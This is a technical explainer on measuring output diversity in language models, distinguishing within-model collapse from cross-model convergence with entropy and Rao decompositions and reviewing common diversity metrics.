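# Loss of output variety within a language model and convergence across models: how to tell them apart

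## Two ways in which language model outputs become alike

Many prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story or a café name, have more than one good answer. Yet language models often give strikingly similar answers to them. One model may give nearly the same answer every time someone asks, which is within-model collapse. Different models may also give the same answer as one another, which is cross-model convergence. Terms such as "mode collapse" and "Artificial Hivemind" often cover both, but either can occur without the other, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

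Fifty answers from one model to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" show how much that model's answers vary, but not whether other models answer similarly. One answer from each of fifty models isn't enough to separate variety within models from differences between them. If forty of those fifty answers compare time to a river, each model may be repetitive, with forty always writing about a river and the other ten never doing so. The same result could also occur if every model writes about a river four times in five, in which case each model has some variety and it makes no difference which one a person asks.

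The four-in-five figure is realistic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models. Telling the two cases apart requires many answers from each of many models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which made the prompt well known, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models.

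### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. So for any prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and each reply is one sample from it. The mode is the most probable answer or group of equivalent answers.

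Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At a temperature of $T=1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. As $T$ approaches 0, the top token takes nearly all the probability, and above 1, unlikely tokens become more probable. Suppose that after "Time is a" only two words are possible, "river" with probability 0.8 and "thief" with 0.2. At $T=0.5$, the probability of "river" rises to 0.94, and at $T=2$ it falls to 0.67.

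High temperatures raise the probability of nonsense as well as that of good alternatives. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes that even at $T=1$, the occasional very improbable token can spoil a text. The usual remedy is top-p sampling, which *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes as drawing only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a threshold $p$, often 0.9.

At temperature 0, almost any model repeats itself, however broad its distribution, so a claim of within-model collapse means little without the sampling settings. Raising the temperature also restores less variety than one might expect. If "river" has a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1 in the example above, a temperature of 2 lowers it only to 0.91.

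Many users can no longer set the temperature. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers (a tree, a cheese, a tool), eight times per prompt, and later repeated this with a requested temperature of 0. The spread of answers did not shrink for 47 of the models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Parikh reached the models through OpenRouter, whose documentation lists temperature and top-p among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

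### Where the distribution comes from

Training shapes the distribution in stages. In pretraining, developers start from random parameters and train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, does not yet suit specific practical uses. Everything after that is post-training, and its main methods usually come in this order:

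- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** uses the same next-token objective on pairs of prompts and example responses, so that the model learns to follow instructions.
- **Preference optimization** uses judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those judgments and supplies the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains on the pairs themselves.
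- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the learned reward with a fixed rule, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) calls a "deterministic rule-based verifier". It might compare a final number with the known solution.

Most companies publish little about these stages, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of a whole family of models with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one on selected high-quality data and one on long documents, and then SFT, DPO and RLVR. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, work on the base took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The team also trained a variant, RL-Zero, by applying RLVR directly to the base model. Releases like this let outsiders sample responses to the same prompt before and after each stage.

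Any stage could narrow a model's distribution, move it toward the answers that other models already give, or do both.

### Measuring likeness with embeddings

With one-word answers, a researcher can simply count matches. Longer answers need some measure of likeness, and the common choice is an embedding model, which assigns each text a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts with vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

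$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between answers from 23 openly available models to 390 prompts in 13 languages, with fifty answers per model and prompt. The average similarity was 0.857 for two answers from the same model, 0.750 for two from different models, and 0.657 for two from different people. Switching models therefore added more variety than asking the same model again, but less than asking another person. The human answers were only about a quarter as long as the models', which could affect the comparison. Davey and colleagues checked that length did not explain the gap for same-model pairs, but reported no such check for pairs of different models.

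Unrelated ideas score well above zero when they answer the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median score of about 0.11 for answers to different prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 for answers that expressed different ideas in reply to the same prompt. Davey and colleagues used different prompts from theirs, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but a good part of the 0.750 probably reflects the shared prompt.

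### The two failures and their four combinations

Within-model collapse means that repeated samples from one model, given one prompt, are nearly all alike. Cross-model convergence means that different models, given one prompt, produce similar outputs or favour the same answer. Collapse is thus a property of one distribution, and convergence a relation between several. That leaves four combinations:

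| Combination | One model, asked repeatedly | Several models, compared | Where more variety lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and different | Many metaphors | Each model has its own stock | Asking again, or switching models |
| Varied but interchangeable | Many metaphors | All models share one stock | Asking again |
| Repetitive but different | One metaphor | Each model has its own | Switching models |
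| Repetitive and alike | One metaphor | The same one everywhere | Neither |

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the same four cases in terms from ecology and call only the last one a "hivemind". They also point out that a low figure for total variety is not enough to decide whether to diversify each model or combine more models.

In Parikh's one-word answers, the 105 models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree. With a share that high, nearly every model must give "oak" on nearly every run, so the models are both repetitive individually and similar to each other. A lower share is ambiguous. When the models were asked for a gemstone, the pooled answers were diamond (30%), sapphire (27%), ruby (21%) and emerald (14%). Those percentages could arise because each model spreads its answers over the four stones, or because each model always names the same stone but different models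 name different ones.

Claude Fable 5 comes close to "repetitive but different". Across all the prompts, it averaged fewer than two distinct answers in eight runs. It named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while the usual answer was cheddar. But some of its differences from other models are shallow. Most models name apple as their fruit, and Claude Fable 5 named mango in all eight runs. Mango is the most common alternative, making up 77% of all answers other than apple, and GPT-5.6 Terra also named it in all eight runs.

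It is harder to tell whether a model is "varied but interchangeable". At the ordinary temperature, WizardLM-2, released by a Microsoft research team in 2024, gave a wide range of answers and was among the most unusual models in the panel. At temperature 0, where only its top answers appear, it was the most conventional of all 105. Whether it has converged with the others depends on which half of the definition one applies: similar outputs or the same favourite answer.

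Outputs can also be alike in one respect and not in another. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared 18 models on 25 properties of their text. Two answers to the same prompt differed in vocabulary variety by an average of 38.2 points if they came from different models and 21.6 if they came from the same model. Randomly paired answers differed by 46.5. The models therefore remained considerably different in vocabulary variety, but we can infer little from this about whether they had the same ideas.

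Outputs should sometimes be alike. Every model should answer 56 to "What is seven times eight?" every time. Agreement is suspicious only when it exceeds what one would expect if nothing were wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that researchers choose this expectation, called the null model, and that their choice can change the conclusion.

### What each failure costs

Within-model collapse first affects people who sample the same model repeatedly. A novelist who asks for twenty plots gets one plot in twenty wordings. A developer who generates training data for another system pays for thousands of examples and receives a few dozen distinct ones. Both can get more variety by using several models if those models differ from one another, but not if the models have also converged. On Parikh's evidence, a person who consults three assistants is "drawing three samples from nearly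 the same distribution".

The usual worry for a society is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on highly correlated ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated firms that screen job applicants with language models, each firm interviewing the top quarter of its own ranking. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, the share of applicants with no interview would be $0.75^{20}$, about 0.3%. If all twenty used one model that always produced the same ranking, it would be 75%. In the simulation, when each firm picked one of the available models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

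Random ranking is a strict standard, since an unsuitable applicant ought to do badly with most firms. Whether monoculture harms applicants is also disputed. Kim and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by Peng and Garg, who argue that it can benefit applicants on average because those who receive offers have more firms to choose from. Still, the simulation shows that a variety of vendors does not guarantee independent decisions.

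Within-model collapse can also harm society. Most people hear from many other people, as Davey and colleagues observe, but millions may consult the same model. If that model is repetitive, its users receive the same ideas even if every other model produces different ones.

### Two namesakes

The term "mode collapse" comes from earlier work on image generation. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. The generator is rewarded when the discriminator mistakes its images for real, so it can succeed by producing only a few convincing kinds. A generator trained on pictures of all ten handwritten digits may end up drawing only ones and sevens. Language model pretraining differs because it penalizes the model for giving low probability to any text that occurs in the training data. Parikh credits the writer Janus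 with first describing mode collapse in models after RLHF. Jiang and colleagues have since applied the term more broadly, to similarity both within and between models. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) uses a related phrase, "generative monoculture", for the narrowing of a model's output relative to its training data, though the phrase sounds as if it concerned many models.

"Model collapse" is a separate process that happens over successive generations, as developers train each new model on text that earlier models generated. Rare material disappears first; *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the process as removing the tails of the distribution. Within-model collapse can appear in a single model after one round of training. The two may reinforce each other, since repetitive output that reaches the web can end up in the next model's training data. *Linguistic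 Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) treats model collapse and algorithmic monoculture as separate literatures with different questions.

Research on the two failures also developed separately. Some researchers studied how training on human preferences affects the variety of a single model's output. Others, beginning with Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2021, studied what happens when many institutions rely on one algorithm. The two lines of research came together in 2025. Kim and colleagues drew on both and concluded that using several models "is not a panacea" for the narrowness of each, and Jiang and colleagues measured repetition within models and similarity between them on the same set of prompts.

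## Splitting total variety into a within-model and a between-model part

Schaeffer and colleagues use two forests to explain how the two failures combine. Both forests have the same number of trees and the same 50 species. In Forest A, every ten-by-ten plot contains all 50 species in roughly equal numbers. In Forest B, each plot contains a single species, which differs from plot to plot. Any measure of the whole forest's diversity gives the same result for both, even though a single plot is much more diverse in Forest A than in Forest B.

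If each plot stands for a model and each tree for an answer, Forest A is a set of models that each give varied answers but are interchangeable with one another, and Forest B is a set of models that each give repetitive answers but differ from one another. Ecologists tell such forests apart by reporting the average variety within a plot (alpha diversity) and the difference between plots (beta diversity) alongside the variety of the whole forest (gamma diversity). For language models, the corresponding measures are within-model, between-model and pooled variety.

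With a suitable measure, the within-model and between-model parts add up exactly to the pooled total. Shannon entropy works for answers that are either the same or different, and Rao's quadratic entropy works for answers that can be partly alike.

### The entropy identity

If a model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, the Shannon entropy of its answers, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

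Entropy is 0 bits for a model that always gives the same answer and 2 bits for one that chooses evenly among four. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, so an entropy of 2 bits means as much variety as four equally common answers.

Suppose $M$ models contribute equally to a pool. If $p_m$ is the distribution of model $m$ and $\bar p$ is the average of all the distributions, then

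$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) + \mathrm{JSD}(p_1,\dots,p_M).$$

The last term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the models' distributions lie, on average, from the pooled one:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_i p_{m,i}\log_2\frac{p_{m,i}}{\bar p_i}.$$

It is 0 when all the models have the same distribution and positive otherwise.

The identity comes from rearranging a logarithm. For any answer $i$ that model $m$ can give, $-\log \bar p_i$ equals $-\log p_{m,i}$ plus $\log(p_{m,i}/\bar p_i)$. Averaging over all the models' answers turns the left side into the pooled entropy and the two terms on the right into the average entropy and the divergence. The identity is therefore exact for any set of distributions. It also holds when the models have unequal weights, as long as the pool and both averages use the same weights. *Generalization of the Partitioning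 of Shannon Diversity* (Marcon, Scotti and colleagues, 2014) works through the weighted version for communities of trees.

The divergence equals the mutual information between a prediction and the index of the model that made it, as *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) points out. If someone picks a model at random and shows you its answer without naming the model, the divergence is the number of bits you learn, on average, about which model it was. It is zero if the models are interchangeable.

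### Two models and four answers

The smallest useful example has two models and four possible answers, A to D. In the table, a "match" means that two independent draws give the same answer. The last two columns give the probability of a match.

| The two models | Average entropy (bits) | Pooled entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Match within a model | Match across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
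| Both choose evenly among A, B, C and D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| One always gives A, the other always B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both always give A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One chooses evenly between A and B, the other between C and D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The pair of models that share all four answers and the pair that divide them two and two both have a pooled entropy of 2 bits, just as the two forests have equal total diversity. But switching from one model to the other gives new answers only in the second pair.

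The difference is easy to see in effective numbers, which multiply where entropies add. The sharing models have four answers each and count as one model ($4 \times 1 = 4$), while the dividing models have two answers each and count as two models ($2 \times 2 = 4$). *How to partition diversity* (2014) describes beta diversity as this effective number of distinct communities. Similarly, a panel of 25 language models with a divergence of 1 bit would count as two completely different models.

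Since the divergence is never negative, the pool is always at least as varied as the average model, but it can be less varied than the most varied model. For example, combining a model that chooses evenly among A to D with one that always gives A yields an entropy of 1.55 bits, below the first model's 2 bits. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) reports a similar result for real text, with an entropy of sentence constructions of 3.265 for all the models' output together and 3.284 for the most varied single model.

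### What small samples do to the split

The identity holds for samples as well as for true distributions, but small samples understate the variety within models and overstate the variety between them. With one answer per model, every model's sample has an entropy of 0, so all the variety appears to lie between models. Two answers per model help only a little. If a model chooses evenly among four answers, two draws differ three times in four, so the average sample entropy is 0.75 bits instead of 2, and identical models would seem to differ. Marcon and colleagues recommend correcting for this bias. It is larger for Shannon entropy than for measures based on matches, because Shannon entropy gives more weight to rare answers.

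Long answers create a worse problem, because fifty stories from each of ten models will almost certainly be 500 different texts. If each distinct text is its own category, each model's sample has an entropy of $\log_2 50$, or 5.64 bits, and the pool has $\log_2 500$, or 8.97 bits. The divergence is then 3.32 bits, the highest possible value for ten models, and it would be just as high if all ten were copies of one model. A researcher must either sort the stories into groups, such as plots, before computing entropy, or use a measure that accounts for degrees of similarity.

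### Rao's quadratic entropy

Rao's quadratic entropy is the average dissimilarity of two independent draws. If $d_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity between answers $i$ and $j$, then

$$Q(p) = \sum_i\sum_j p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}.$$

If all pairs of different answers have a dissimilarity of 1, $Q$ is the probability that two draws differ. If dissimilarities are graded, $Q$ also reflects how far apart the answers are. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) describes the ecological version, in which two communities can have equally even species counts but different values of $Q$ because one contains similar species and the other very different ones. $Q$ is also the same whether a researcher lists two identical answers separately or together, as *Schoenberg-Rao distances* (2020) proves.

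For embeddings, the usual dissimilarity is 1 minus the cosine. When every vector has length 1, this is half the squared distance between the vectors. Let $\mu_m$ be the centre of model $m$'s answers, meaning the average of their vectors. If the answers are nearly alike, their vectors point the same way and the average has a length close to 1. If they're varied, the vectors partly cancel and the average is shorter. The quadratic entropy of one model is exactly $1 - \|\mu_m\|^2$, and for $M$ models with an overall centre $\bar\mu$,

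$$Q_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(1-\|\mu_m\|^2\right) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \|\mu_m-\bar\mu\|^2.$$

This is the familiar rule that total variance equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages.

Schaeffer and colleagues state that the split is exact when each model contributes the same number of answers and the between-model part uses the centres without rescaling them. For their charts, however, they rescale each centre to length 1 before comparing them, so the plotted parts sum to about 0.375 rather than the pooled value of 0.341.

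The dissimilarity must also behave like a squared distance. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* (Chiu and Chao, 2014) warns that otherwise the pool can come out less varied than its average member. Suppose one model chooses evenly among three metaphors and another chooses evenly among three different ones. A judge scores every pair by hand, giving a dissimilarity of 1 to different metaphors from the same model and 0.5 to metaphors from different models. Two draws then differ by 0.67 on average within a model and by 0.58 in the pool, so the between-model part would be −0.08, which has no sensible meaning. Scores from human or AI judges can cause this problem, but cosine dissimilarity between embeddings of length 1 can't.

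### Why raw similarity between models mixes the two failures

A common test for convergence compares one answer from each of two models. How similar the answers are depends on how repetitive each model is, as well as on whether the models favour the same answers.

If two models have distributions $p$ and $q$, draws from the first match each other with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, which *Near-optimal algorithms for private estimation and sequential testing of collision probability* (2025) calls the collision probability. It is $1/k$ for a model that chooses evenly among $k$ answers. A draw from one model matches a draw from the other with probability $\sum_i p_i q_i$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality links the three probabilities:

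$$\sum_i p_i q_i \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}.$$

The probability that outputs from two different models match is at most the geometric mean of each model's probability of producing the same output twice. The two are equal only when the models have identical output distributions.

Two models that each choose evenly among the same 100 answers will match 1% of the time, while two models that always give the same answer will match 100% of the time. The models in each pair have identical distributions, so both pairs have converged completely, and the difference in match rate comes entirely from within-model collapse.

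The bound also means that two models can match very often only if each repeats itself often. If they match 90% of the time, the geometric mean of their self-match chances must be at least 90%, so neither chance can be below 81%. Two repetitive models don't necessarily match each other, since each may repeat a different answer.

The same rule applies to embeddings, with average cosine similarity in place of matches. Across a panel, answers from the same model must on average be at least as similar as answers from different models, apart from sampling error. Davey and colleagues found average similarities of 0.857 for the same model and 0.750 for different models. The rule already implies that order, so only the size of the gap is informative.

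Other measures of disagreement can also mix the two failures. The cross-entropy of two distributions is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 q_i$. For two identical models that choose evenly among four answers, it is 2 bits. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) replaced cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence because cross-entropy can be large for models that almost agree.

### Comparing the centres

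To remove the effect of repetition, a researcher can compare the centres of the two distributions. If each possible answer has its own axis, the centre of a model's answers is simply its list of probabilities, and

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|p-q\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i p_i^2+\sum_i q_i^2\Big) - \sum_i p_i q_i.$$

Half the squared distance between the centres is the average self-match chance minus the cross-match chance. This is 1% minus 1% for the identical models with 100 answers and 100% minus 100% for those with one answer. Both differences are 0, as they should be for identical models.

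*Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) builds a statistical test on this formula. The test counts matches within each sample and between the two samples. It never compares a draw with itself, because that would always match and make the models look more repetitive than they are. For embeddings, the same subtraction gives half the squared distance between the models' average vectors.

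Subtraction doesn't entirely remove the effect of breadth. In the table of four cases, the pair in which one model always answers A and the other always answers B scores 1, while the pair in which each model splits its answers between two options scores only 1/2. In both pairs, the two models have no answers in common. Broad models spread their probability thinly, so their centres lie close together even when their answers don't overlap. Rao's between-model part has the same weakness. The divergence is 1 bit for both pairs, and Marcon and colleagues note that, in the family of measures they study, only Shannon's between-group part does not depend on variety within groups.

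*Relational Compression* (2026) avoids the problem by dividing the cross-match chance by the geometric mean of the self-match chances, which gives the cosine of the angle between the two lists of probabilities. It is 1 for both pairs of identical models in the table and 0 for both pairs with no shared answers. Schaeffer and colleagues do much the same for embeddings by rescaling the centres to length 1, which is why they accept parts that no longer add up to the total.

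### The share of variety that lies between models

Dividing the between-model part by the total gives the share of variety that lies between models, say 3%, but this share does not reliably show how different the models are. Geneticists have long used a ratio of this kind, called $G_{ST}$, to compare groups of animals or plants by the gene variants they carry. Jost, Archer and colleagues (2018) show in *Differentiation measures for conservation genetics* that $G_{ST}$ is a poor measure of how different the groups are.

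In their first example, ten groups have only one variant each. Because no group has any variety of its own, the between-group share is 100% whether all ten groups carry different variants or nine of them carry the same one. In another example, two groups have 20 equally common variants each, with no overlap. The between-group share is only 3%, because two draws from one group already differ 95% of the time and pooling the groups raises that only to 97.5%.

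Jost and colleagues recommend 1 minus the ratio of the average cross-match chance to the average self-match chance. This gives 1 for groups that share no variants, however varied each group is, and 0.2 for the ten groups of which nine are identical. With entropy, they divide the between-group part by its largest possible value instead of by the total. For language models, the between-model share can be 3% even if the models never give the same answer as each other, because the share mostly reflects how varied each model is.

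### Similar distributions and shared favourites

Convergence can also mean that models have the same most likely answer, which the divergence doesn't measure directly. Suppose one model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, and another does the opposite. Their divergence is only 0.03 bits, although their most likely answers differ. If one model gives A 99% of the time and the other 51%, with B making up the rest, the divergence is 0.27 bits, although A is the most likely answer for both. At temperature 0, the first two models would give different answers, while the second two would both always give A.

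Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) found a real case of this in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*. They trained groups of five models, some on English text and others on DNA sequences, to fill in missing tokens. Within each group, the models saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. The DNA models seemed to agree about as well as the text models did, as measured by the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. But the DNA models were alike in their uncertainty, giving many tokens similar probabilities in nearly every prediction. When the researchers kept only the most probable tokens, as top-p sampling does, the distances between text models barely changed, while those between DNA models grew because their most probable tokens differed.

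Equal centres in an embedding space don't guarantee equal distributions either. One model might alternate between very cheerful and very gloomy stories, and another between very formal and very casual ones. If each model's extremes average to the same centre, Rao's between-model part is 0, even though the models write different stories.

### Limits of the between-model part

The divergence can never exceed the logarithm of the number of models, because the most you can learn from an answer is which model wrote it. The maximum is 1 bit for two models and 4.64 bits for 25, so raw values from panels of different sizes aren't comparable. *Mathematical constraints on FST* describes the same problem in genetics. A between-group measure closely related to $G_{ST}$ was unexpectedly higher among six chimpanzee populations than between humans and chimpanzees. The paper resolved this puzzle by comparing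 each value with its maximum.

The result also depends on which models are in the panel. One model that always gives A and one that always gives B have a divergence of 1 bit. Add eight new versions of the first model that also always give A, and the divergence falls to 0.47 bits, although the two original models are as different as before. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) argues that splitting a group into identical parts shouldn't change the result, so here the nine versions would share the weight of one model. Equal weights favour whichever company has the most entries because, as *DISCO* (2025) points out, listing a model several times is equivalent to giving it more weight. Weights based on the number of users would suit a question about what the public reads, while equal weights suit a question about what is on offer.

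Schaeffer and colleagues' panel has 15 models from three companies: four from Google, six from Anthropic and five from OpenAI. The divergence between 15 models can be at most 3.91 bits, but if each company's models were identical to one another, it could be at most 1.57 bits. Treating each company as a single source would leave the total variety unchanged but move differences between a company's own models from the between part to the within part.

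The groups can also be decoding strategies for a single model, such as sampling at different temperatures. Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) use a similar split to compare such strategies in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*. So if a researcher samples two models at different temperatures, some of the difference between their outputs may come from the temperatures rather than the models.

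The between-model part also doesn't distinguish differences in style from differences in ideas. Suppose one model always writes "Time is a river" and another always writes "Time flows like a river". Their divergence is 1 bit, the maximum for two models, if we count distinct texts, but 0 if we count distinct ideas. Embeddings place the two sentences close together, but a model's habits of length, tone or formatting can still shift its centre away from those of other models.

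Entropy can separate differences in ideas from differences in wording. *The Divergence Index* (2015) credits the economist Henri Theil with the rule that total entropy equals the entropy between groups of categories plus the average entropy within those groups. If each group contains all the wordings of one idea, the entropy of the texts equals the entropy of the ideas plus the average entropy of the wordings for a given idea. The divergence between models splits in the same way, into a part for ideas and a part for wording.

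Someone still has to decide which texts express the same idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted metaphors about time, they kept "river", "ocean" and "tide" apart. They acknowledge that merging the three, or dividing "river" further, would change the effective number of ideas.

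## What the common diversity metrics measure

Researchers usually compare answers with automatic metrics rather than sorting thousands of them into ideas by hand. These metrics use the answers' words, embeddings or logical relations, or the output of a trained classifier. Each metric detects only some kinds of difference, so two metrics can rank the same models in opposite orders.

The metaphors "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" share most of their words but express different ideas. "The hours flow like water" expresses the same idea as "Time is a river" without using any of the same words.

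### Counting shared words

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number:

$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{\text{different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams}}.$$

Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word runs in a set of outputs divided by the total number of two-word runs. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six runs, four of them different, so they score 0.67. "Time is a river" and "The hours flow like water" contain seven, all different, so they score the maximum of 1 even though they use the same metaphor.

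Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer, because common phrases recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the number of different n-grams, $N$, by the number one would expect from random draws. If $C$ n-grams come from $V$ equally likely possibilities, then

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

The correction does not account for paraphrase. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training stages, sampling 16 answers per prompt. On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished reasoning model, indicating much more variety, while the average embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, indicating much less. Some of the rise in EAD may reflect less repetition inside each story,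 since a pooled count of n-grams can't distinguish repetition within a text from repetition across texts.

Self-BLEU adapts a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a text's n-grams, usually one to four words long, also occur in a reference text, with a penalty for texts that are too short. Self-BLEU scores each of a model's $K$ answers against all the others and takes the average:

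$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\text{BLEU}\left(x_k,\{x_j : j\neq k\}\right).$$

A high Self-BLEU score means that the answers repeat each other's wording. Like Distinct-n, the metric can count paraphrases as variety. The score also tends to rise as a researcher collects more answers from an unchanged model, because a phrase counts as matched if it occurs in any other answer.

### Comparing meanings

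Mean embedding distance is the average cosine distance over all pairs of answers:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{j<k}\left(1-\cos(u_j,u_k)\right).$$

Mean pairwise distance is Rao's quadratic entropy, except that it doesn't compare each answer with itself. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) halves the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two because of scaling alone. The paper also warns that noisy or irrelevant text raises the score.

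Cosine similarity is an imperfect measure of whether two answers share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model sort answers to 15 prompts by their core idea, then compared pairs that shared an idea with pairs that did not. The pair with the shared idea had the higher cosine about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Averaging loses further information, because a pool with one dominant idea and a few very different ones can have the same mean distance as a pool of mild rephrasings.

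Contradiction scores use a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The score rises when outputs contradict each other and falls when one implies another. It can distinguish "Time heals everything" from "Time heals nothing", which an embedding model may place close together.

A high score may reflect incoherence or wrong answers rather than a range of viewpoints. On the scale that Karouzos and colleagues use, a value above 1.0 means that contradictions outweigh implications. The Olmo 3 reasoning model's score stayed above 1.0 on prompts about contested values, even though its answers had become much more similar by embedding distance. The researchers could not determine whether the model was expressing several viewpoints or was incoherent. When they suppressed its written reasoning on school-level math problems,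 its score rose from 0.70 to 0.87, but embedding distance did not change. They attribute the rise to a wider range of wrong answers.

### Effective numbers from eigenvalues

The Vendi Score turns similarities into an effective number of answers. A researcher fills a $K \times K$ matrix with the similarity of every pair, divides it by $K$ and computes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. These add up to 1 and describe how the answers divide among independent directions. The score is

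$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right),$$

which is 1 if all the answers are identical and $K$ if every pair has a similarity of 0.

With embeddings, the second case almost never occurs. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, different ideas in reply to one prompt typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.7. If 16 answers each contained a different idea and every pair had a similarity of exactly 0.7, their Vendi Score would be only 3.9. Karouzos and colleagues report scores of about 3.4 for the Olmo 3 base model and 1.8 after post-training, also with 16 answers per prompt. The drop is informative, but a score of 3.4 does not mean that the base model had only three or four ideas.

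Effective rank applies the same formula to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, rescaled to add up to 1. The covariance matrix, by contrast, describes how the answers spread around their average, leaving out whatever they all share. Because the eigenvalues are rescaled, effective rank measures how many directions the answers spread in, but not how far. If every answer moved nine-tenths of the way towards the average, the effective rank would not change.

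This blind spot appeared when Schaeffer and colleagues compared metaphors on twelve topics. "Time" had the lowest within-model variety by Rao's quadratic entropy but the second highest by effective rank. Most of the answers were close to the river metaphor, but the small differences among them pointed in many directions.

### Counting functionally distinct answers

NoveltyBench, a benchmark that Yiming Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, counts answers that differ in a way a user would care about. The researchers collected human judgments of whether two answers were equivalent and trained a classifier to reproduce them. The classifier sorts a model's answers into groups of equivalents, and the metric is the number of groups. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the classifier ranks an equivalent pair above a non-equivalent one 81% of the time on human-labelled pairs not seen in training.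 That is higher than the 73% for cosine, although the two figures come from different answers and labels.

A count of distinct answers ignores how often each one occurs. Forty-nine answers about rivers and one about a thief give a count of two, and so do twenty-five of each. The count also grows with the number of samples, so "four distinct answers" means little unless the reader knows whether there were ten samples or a hundred.

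The classifier also applies the same definition of equivalence to every prompt. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) compared its output with human judgments on several types of task. For requests with many correct answers, such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country", the classifier's rank correlation with human judgment was 0.13, compared with 0.82 for embedding distance. Each type of task had 15 pairs of answers, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the classifier evidently does not suit every kind of question.

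### From one model to several

BLEU, embedding distance and contradiction scores all compare two texts, so researchers can use them across models by taking each text from a different model. The result still mixes convergence with each model's own repetition, for the reasons given in the previous section, so researchers need to compare it with the within-model figure.

Distinct-n, EAD, self-BLEU, the Vendi Score, effective rank and counts of distinct answers all measure variety within one set of texts. To detect convergence with them, a researcher must pool the models' samples and compare the pooled score with each model's separate score. If two models each give five distinct answers, a pooled count near five means that they mostly give the same answers, since the count would be ten if none overlapped.

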